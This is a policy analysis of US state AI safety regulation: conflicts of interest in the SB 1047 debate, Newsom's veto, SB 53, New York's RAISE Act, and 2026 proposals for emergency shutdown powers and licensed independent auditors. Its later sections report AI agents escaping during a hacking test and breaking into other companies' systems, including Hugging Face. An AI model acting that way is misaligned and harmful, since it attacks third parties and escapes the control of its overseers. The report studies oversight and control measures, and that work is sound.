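Each side has also attributed the other's position to financial interests. Andreessen (2023) wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". Supporters of safety bills point out that his firm, a16z, invests in companies those bills would regulate. Both accusations have some basis, but they explain less than the accusers think, because many of the interests give reasons both to support and to oppose regulation, and several people held their views before they had the interests.

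### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler, who developed the theory of regulatory capture, argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Capture can happen without bribery when officials who know less than the companies ask them for advice, and the companies give advice that suits them. Several works consider AI especially prone to capture, including *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which cites AI's rapid innovation, the gap between what companies and regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, could also try to control an AI regulator.

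In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle, a former US regulatory official, explained how self-interested rules win public support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban without the Baptists.

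Andreessen moved the story to national Prohibition and applied it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, but this is weak evidence of capture, because banks can grow for many other reasons and these banks fought large parts of the law.

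The big developers' opposition to SB 1047 counts against Andreessen's theory. The theory fits 2026 better, when Anthropic and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Even then, a company may ask for a rule because it expects to profit or because it thinks the rule is necessary. The text of a bill is better evidence of capture than the list of its supporters. Provisions that impose high fixed costs on small competitors would suggest capture, while an exemption for small developers would count against it.

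*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another regulatory economist, extends the theory to people who want fewer rules. Someone who sincerely believes in open software can give cover to an investor who would earn more without regulation.

### Andreessen Horowitz's investments

a16z's *The Power Brokers* lists OpenAI, xAI and Databricks among the firm's holdings. Companies it has invested in make up 44 percent of the total value of AI "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion), although a16z owns only part of each. AI accounted for 28 percent of its deals in the first months of 2024, up from 15 percent in 2021, according to CB Insights (2024). The firm also led a 2023 funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

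a16z owned shares in OpenAI and xAI, so it had money at stake in SB 1047, but it is less clear which outcome would have earned it more. Higher costs under the bill would have made both companies less valuable. If the bill had also kept out new competitors, as a16z argued it would, the same shares would have gained value. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who controls xAI, supported it. Because its holdings included some of the largest AI developers, a16z was speaking for more than "Little Tech".

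Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, argues that weak regulation would increase the firm's profits and describes 18 of its most controversial investments. These include gambling platforms, AI companions and a $1 million investment in a company that runs thousands of fake social media accounts. Johnston leads the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, and he chose the worst cases.

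His examples have little to do with SB 1047, which would not have covered companies like these. These companies would lose more from application-level regulation, which a16z says it prefers. a16z's support for extra protections for children could cost some of them money, which is a small point in the firm's favor.

### The researchers' employers and companies

LeCun worked for Meta from 2013 until late 2025, so when he defended open models he was also defending his employer's strategy. His new company, AMI Labs, gains if investors share his low opinion of language models. But in 2019, long before any safety bill, he dismissed the fear that machines would dominate people, and he criticized language models while Meta was spending billions of dollars on them.

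Ng runs AI Fund, which he started in 2018 to create and finance AI companies, and he joined Amazon's board in April 2024. Amazon sells computing power and had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, so he had ties to a developer the bill might have covered. But AI Fund's companies mostly build products, and Ng recommends regulating products. His view of extinction risk also predates these interests. In 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

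Li's financial ties look more awkward. In 2024 she founded World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces, and a16z was one of its main investors. The press reported the investment that July, about three weeks before she published her article against a bill that a16z was fighting. Her readers had good reason to want to know about it. But Hinton also invested in World Labs, and he supported the bill. The two cases aren't equal, because a founder depends on a lead investor far more than a small shareholder depends on her. Still, a stake in the company did not by itself determine a person's position on the bill.

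Hinton gave up a financial interest when he left Google, and he had changed his mind while the company was still paying him. He was also 75 and close to retirement, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

Bengio changed his mind in 2023 and kept his university post. He launched LawZero only in 2025, with about $30 million from donors, and governments have since promised it much more. His nonprofit now benefits when people worry about AI, so money is a more plausible influence on what he says today than on what he wrote in 2023.

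Reputation could matter as much as money to scientists this successful, though such a motive is even harder to check than shareholdings. LeCun would lose prestige if language models led to human-level AI, and Hinton and Bengio would lose it if the dangers they warn about never appeared. Andreessen suspects some worried inventors of exaggerating the danger to make their own work look more important.

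### The money behind safety groups

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is one of the largest private funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. The center's political arm then became a sponsor of California's SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps a legislator develop and promote it.

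Andreessen's complaint has some merit here. A researcher who lives on such grants has a reason not to conclude that AI is safe, and a group founded to prevent a catastrophe would have trouble raising money if nobody feared one. But many people who can do this research could earn far more at an AI company, so money is a poor explanation for why they chose it, though it may better explain why they stay.

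Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had a more direct conflict of interest. He co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the security of AI models. SB 1047 required annual audits, and companies preparing for them might have become Gray Swan's customers. After critics pointed this out in July 2024, Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same. He kept supporting the bill, which suggests that the shares were not his main reason.

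### Anthropic's listing and the statement against it

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, so they would keep about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. They also have an interest in the value of the shares they give away, because their chosen causes receive more if the share price rises.

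According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, since a company that hides a serious risk from its investors can face lawsuits. But four of the co-founders had taken the same position in 2023, when there were no public shareholders to warn, by signing a Center for AI Safety statement on the risk of extinction (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

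The same center turned against the company the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the center "joined" the coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

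The signers included Hendrycks, Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who all consider advanced AI a threat to humanity. They also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and a defender of open models. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, LeCun, Ng and Li were not among the names published with it.

The wording may partly explain this alliance. The signers accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety meant that the company had tried to weaken safety bills. An accelerationist could sign the same sentence because they thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation. The coalition therefore agreed on Anthropic's motives but not on what the law should require.

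Several signers had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI in 2023, for a symbolic salary of one dollar. The funders' interests, however, favored Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were among the company's earliest investors. Yet Tegmark, who chairs that institute, and the center that Moskovitz's foundation had supported both attacked Anthropic shortly before its listing.

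The easiest charge to check concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week training delay. The timing fits a cynical reading, since investors had already paid for their shares, but also a favorable one, since the founders still held theirs.

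### Employees who argued against their employers

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the public alarm of September 2026, left about ten weeks before the listing. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Employees usually keep shares they have already earned, so resigning may have cost him less than it seems, but attacking the company could only lower the value of those shares.

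Other employees spoke up without leaving. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes an open letter from the summer of 2026 that called for controls on the pace of AI development. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier companies had signed it, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The signatures are weaker evidence against a financial motive than they seem, because Amodei and other executives also signed, and a slowdown that binds every competitor might save their companies money. But 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them expected trouble at work.

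In Severin Field's survey, industry respondents agreed only slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers disagreed. If employers determined opinions, industry respondents should have been much less worried than academics. Opinions differed much more by type of work than by employer, though people who are already worried are more likely to choose safety research.

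### Research on industry influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts were mostly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Andreessen has nearly the opposite fear, that strict rules will protect big companies. The interviews record what informed people believe, so they can't show how often companies succeed.

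*Brainrot* (2026) argues that industry, nonprofits and academics all compete to decide which AI risks governments address first, so a group can influence regulation without changing the text of any bill.

Researchers have also measured how much AI science depends on companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that, among AI faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Hinton, Li and Russell each have ties to one of these universities. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Academics who want to study such models need the companies' cooperation, which may make them reluctant to criticize the companies. Neither study tested whether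 this dependence changed anyone's opinion about regulation.

Medicine offers better evidence that funding might influence researchers' conclusions. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical research, found that studies paid for by drug and device makers reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the difference, so funding can influence results in ways that are hard to see in any one paper.

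### How much a motive should count

An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. Regardless of its investments, a16z was right that the summer version of SB 1047 had no cost threshold for fine-tuning, and anyone could confirm this by reading the bill. Motive matters more for claims that people have to take on trust, such as a forecast that companies will leave California or a promise that a model is safe.

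Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 50 percent chance of doing more harm than good, and then hears an expert call it harmful. How far this should change the legislator's mind depends on how likely the expert was to say so if the bill would do more harm than good, and how likely if it would not. The percentages in the first two columns of figures are invented to illustrate this.

| Expert | Calls a harmful bill harmful | Calls a good bill harmful | Chance that the bill is harmful, after hearing the expert |
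|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Would lose money under the bill | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Would make money under the bill | 30% | 5% | 86% |

The second expert's opinion is worth almost nothing, but it is not evidence that the bill is good. The third expert's opinion is worth the most because it goes against their own interest. By this reasoning, Musk's support for a bill that could have covered xAI deserved more attention than OpenAI's opposition, unless he expected the bill to hurt his competitors more than xAI.

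Legislators can make such adjustments only if the interests are public. Witnesses and opinion writers could disclose their investments, employers and major donors, as medical journals already require of their authors. The same rule should apply to venture capital firms, grant-funded nonprofits and professors with start-ups.

Disclosure helps people decide whom to trust, but they can't learn from it whether a model is dangerous. To find that out, governments need tests by people who take no money from developers or campaigners. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for AI research. CalCompute, the public cloud planned in SB 1047, could have helped a little by letting academics study large models without company funding.

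## State laws in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York started with bills that would have kept dangerous models off the market. Their governors instead signed laws that require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. After AI agents attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, California returned to several ideas its governor had rejected two years earlier.

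### SB 1047 in the legislature

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. His first version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that performed about as well as one trained with that many operations would have in 2024. A developer could avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination", concluding before training that the model would not have a hazardous capability. The April text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed this a "limited duty exemption". Developers of models without the exemption would have to send an annual certification to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology.

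The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, before most of the opposition had organized. Wiener and the Assembly then amended it repeatedly.

| When (2024) | Change | Whose objection it answered |
|---|---|---|
| June | Added the $100 million cost test and dropped the rule about models with similar performance | Start-ups, which feared that the bill would soon cover cheap models |
| June | Limited the shutdown duty for copies outside the developer's control | Open-source developers |
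| June | Widened protection for whistleblowers | Current and former employees of AI companies |
| August | Replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury with a signed statement | Y Combinator and the start-ups that signed its letter |
| August | Dropped the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic |
| August | Allowed civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic |
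| August | Changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" | a16z and others who found the standard vague |
| August | Added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | a16z and open-source developers |

Nearly all these changes made the bill milder, but the whistleblower amendment made it stronger. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google complained that existing law mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. Shortly before, Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing valuable shares. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, helped add the protection. One of the employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without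 the required approval. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led someone to report it promptly. The big companies' long letters to legislators hardly mentioned this part of the bill.

The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications, set up accreditation for auditors and issued guidance on preventing harm. When Anthropic asked Wiener to remove it, he told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to the idea. The August amendments removed the division but kept much of the state's authority. They gave some of the division's work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, and enlarged the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the division, from five members to nine.

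The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives an earlier count of 41–9, which changed because members may add their votes after the roll call. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote in May to nine, even though the bill had become milder. Support had fallen by only two votes, so much of the increase probably came from senators who had not voted in May.

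### Letters from Congress

Several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, giving Newsom support within his own party for a veto. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener in early August that he was focusing on speculative dangers and neglecting familiar ones such as misinformation and discrimination. On 15 August she and seven other House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that federal scientists had not finished the testing standards that companies would need to rely on, and that the bill would discourage open-source development. They wrote before the August amendments were available in print.

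Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement the next day. She cited Fei-Fei Li at length, describing her as California's top AI academic and repeating her warning about damage to innovation. She also cited Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo. She did not mention Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who had written in favor of the bill nine days earlier.

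Trade groups then used these statements in their own campaign. On 28 August, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) listed Pelosi, members of Congress and "national AI leaders" as signs of growing opposition. Pelosi had partly relied on Li and Lofgren, so counting each name as a separate judgment of the bill would overstate how many experts had studied it.

### Polls that asked different questions

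Groups on both sides commissioned polls about SB 1047, and the results depended heavily on how the pollsters described it.

| Sponsor | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation (July) | A California bill requiring safety tests of advanced AI | 59% | 20% |
| The same (early August) | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a company failed to take precautions | 65% | 25% |
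| The same (late August) | A similar description | 70% | 13% |
| Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill | A proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks | 77% | not given |
| California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | A new state agency, large fines for small start-ups, and companies that might leave | 28% | 46% |

The Chamber's question was the most slanted. The Chamber told respondents that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", although hardly any small start-up could have afforded to train a covered model. The AI Policy Institute described the duties more accurately but said little about their cost, and few people object to safety tests when no drawback is mentioned.

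Most Californians had probably never heard of the bill before a pollster explained it. The polls are good evidence that people liked the idea of testing powerful AI, but much weaker evidence of their views on disputed details such as compute thresholds and the duties of open-source developers. They also did not show whether voters would remember Newsom's decision.

### What Newsom wrote

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, which put him at odds with the groups urging the veto. The trade groups' letter had called the harms targeted by the bill "theoretical", and a Chamber of Progress policy director compared the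 bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in the group's *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024).

Newsom also did not accept OpenAI's argument that national security risks should be left to the federal government. He thought a law in California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He noted that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not predict that they would leave. He did not mention open-source models, the shutdown requirement or legal liability in his veto message, though these had taken up much of the summer's debate.

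The argument he did adopt was close to Andrew Ng's. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to prevent harm in hospitals or courts, but the bill's drafters were worried about what a model could do in the wrong hands. A model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if most customers use it to write emails, a use the bill did not regulate.

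Newsom's other main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought it might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. The start-ups, by contrast, feared that the bill would reach small companies. Raising the thresholds would have eased their concern, but meeting Newsom's objection would have required lowering them or using a different test.

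DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, gave Newsom's point some support. It performed nearly as well as the leading American models, but the model it was based on was trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. A law could cover specialized models by giving them a lower threshold, as President Biden's executive order had done for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Their reporting threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one.

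Newsom also wanted regulation to follow "empirical evidence and science", and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply, Mowshowitz objected that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. This reasonably answers the complaint about evidence, because a developer could have changed its methods as researchers learned more. But it is an incomplete summary of the bill, which also required audits and prohibited some releases.

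### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group to help the state write better rules. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, though neither of the others had campaigned against it.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and, as Governor of California (2025) announced, invited comments from the public. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists its main suggestions:

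- require companies to disclose risks and weaknesses;
- have independent third parties evaluate models;
- protect whistleblowers;
- consider a system for informing the government about harmful models.

All four ideas had been in SB 1047 in some form. The group left out the bill's special penalties for harm and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The final report appeared on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. They cited the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. In response to Newsom's request for evidence, they recommended requiring developers to produce more of it. They also thought governments need not wait for a disaster to take a risk seriously, since nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would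 cause great damage.

The report came out while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. Government Technology quotes it as saying that careful state policies could protect consumers and still leave "critical pathways for federal action". Cuéllar, one of the report's leaders, has since joined the AI company Anthropic.

### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). At first the bill dealt mostly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July he added duties based on the working group's report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

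The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But the bill sets no particular standard for what a framework should contain, according to a California Assembly analysis, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

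Before releasing a model, the developer publishes a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that large developers include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments in this report, and that a company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Large developers also send that office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California's *SB 53* exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law, so outside researchers may not learn of dangers that officials know about.

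Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from an earlier version of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The law also omits three features of SB 1047 that drew criticism, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025): new liability for harm, a shutdown requirement, and identity checks on cloud computing customers.

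SB 53 keeps the flaw that Newsom described at greatest length in his message vetoing SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and takes no more account than SB 1047 did of whether a model is used in a hospital or to write emails. Because SB 53 also has a revenue test, it imposes only its lighter duties on some companies that SB 1047 would have covered fully. A start-up such as Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars before it had a product, could train a very powerful model while earning too little revenue to face the full duties.

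### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in early 2025. Their first version required annual outside audits and protected whistleblowers. They dropped both provisions before the final votes, which made the bill harder to attack as burdensome but left the state more dependent on what companies chose to tell it. In June 2025 the bill passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22.

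The bill that went to Governor Kathy Hochul still resembled SB 1047. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models and exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Developers would have to write and publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

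Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders promised to amend it in the next session, a common arrangement in New York. The legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026. The amendments replaced much of the text with provisions modeled on SB 53, including its $500 million revenue test, and removed the ban on risky releases. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

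The changes also created a dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office, which had no counterpart in California, can write rules and will publish annual reports on AI safety. New York also kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, while California usually allows 15 days. Faster reports may help officials warn other targets during an attack, but companies will know less about what happened when they write them.

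The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with the two laws now on the books.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computation, plus large-scale fine-tuners | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53, with an exemption for university research |
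| Testing | Required before release, which is unlawful if an unreasonable risk remains | Developers describe and follow their own methods | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Publication | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Within 72 hours |
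| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None required | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | No duty | No duty |
| Liability and penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model whose training computation cost $1 billion, a hundred times the $1 million figure in either law. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company covered by the heavier duties, which would probably worry more about bad publicity or a customer's lawsuit.

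*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, notes that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

### Explanations of the veto

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave the industry the result it wanted, but he was not simply doing whatever it asked. Companies and investors had campaigned hard against the bill, and its supporters mostly blamed lobbying for the veto. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) reported that Newsom had sided with most of Silicon Valley, and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) thanked him. But he had just signed a series of other AI bills, and CalChamber expected new standards the following year.

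The experts' disagreement made it easier for Newsom to veto the bill. If Li, Ng and Yann LeCun had agreed with Hinton and Bengio, he would have had trouble calling it unscientific. He appointed Li on the same day, which suggests that he valued her opinion. However, he named no researcher in his veto message and did not repeat her main concerns about open-source software and universities.

He had raised the first of those concerns twelve days earlier at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, where he said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. The veto message was therefore an incomplete account of his reasons. The Markup reported that in May he had told another audience that California had to respond to people like Hinton but should not "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object".

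The flaws Newsom described in SB 1047 seem a weaker explanation for his veto. SB 53 also uses a threshold based on computation, and he would have had trouble signing it if he considered such a threshold unacceptable. The two bills differ most in how much they demanded of companies and in the size of their penalties. Newsom could reply that SB 53 fits his request for evidence, because disclosure helps the state find out which risks are real. That would be consistent with his veto message, but it also implies that he objected more to SB 1047's strictness than to its way of choosing models.

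Newsom's political position also mattered. He could not run for governor again, and many people expected him to run for president. A strict law would have upset wealthy donors and an industry that supplied much of the state's tax revenue, while Pelosi and other senior Democrats had already made a veto easier to defend by opposing the bill. An override was unlikely, since it needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

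The available records cannot separate these causes. California's lobbying reports show who paid lobbyists and which bills they worked on, but not what anyone told Governor Newsom. The letters show what he heard, and his message shows what he was willing to defend in public, but neither shows what he would have done without one of the pressures. The contrast with SB 53 is the best evidence because it shows which objections he still held when he considered another bill. It supports the view that Newsom wanted some regulation but did not want to impose heavy duties on an important industry over the objections of his political allies.

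In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to require the kind of "kill switch" he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). By then AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the public had become alarmed. His change of position therefore doesn't show whether he had been waiting for evidence or watching the polls, since either would have given him reason to act.

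### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the largest developers published safety frameworks. This was the easiest part of the law to obey because most of them already had something similar. It is less clear whether they follow their frameworks. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute illustrates how vague wording can make rules that companies write for themselves hard to enforce.

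The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in SB 53. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents physically injured nobody, and they escaped during a test of their hacking skills. SB 1047's broader definition would have been more likely to require a report.

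*Trust but Verify* says SB 53 divides the work sensibly, with companies designing safety practices and officials checking their claims. It also concedes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and which incident reports need urgent attention. New York doesn't yet offer a comparison because its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

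California has used litigation as well as disclosure requirements. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The case could show how far a state can hold a developer responsible for its agents' actions.

### Emergency shutdowns and independent monitors

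Newsom's September 2026 order gave the agencies until 16 November to propose changes. He also had them speed up implementation of two new laws, one setting up a framework for independent organizations that verify AI safety and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Four outside experts advised them: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November.

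*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes a plan under which California would set baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to contain and shut down their models, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) explains that officials could use this power against an immediate threat that the company responsible was unable or unwilling to stop.

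The proposed shutdown power goes further than the one Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, and the Attorney General would have needed a court order. Under the new proposal, a state agency could act without going to court. Acting quickly would help if a group of agents were attacking other computers, but an official with little time might also respond to a false alarm by shutting down a service that hospitals and businesses depend on. The power would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

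Baseline standards for every AI company would address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. They would also make start-ups fear regulation much more than they did in 2024, when the bill's cost threshold excluded nearly all of them. Legislators could reduce the burden by requiring little of companies whose models have no dangerous abilities.

The experts paid particular attention to who hires the auditors. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report recommends that the state issue licenses to auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or skill, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. If a developer can't choose its auditor, it can't reward a lenient one with more work.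 Assigning auditors would address part of Dave Karpf's objection to evaluators who stay only as long as a company wants them, though auditors might still hope for a job at a company they audit.

Lost Coast Outpost lists several other recommendations:

- cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- protect contractors and former employees who report dangers;
- make developers disclose how much computation they use to automate AI research;
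- pay for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors.

The state would also have a standby power to cap the use of AI to develop more advanced AI, but the report does "not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom* calls for an immediate cap, out of concern that officials will recognize the danger too late. A standby power avoids slowing research that may be harmless, but it works only if the state can tell when the risk has become serious. Disclosure of computation would help, though a company could discover a way to speed up its research without using more computers.

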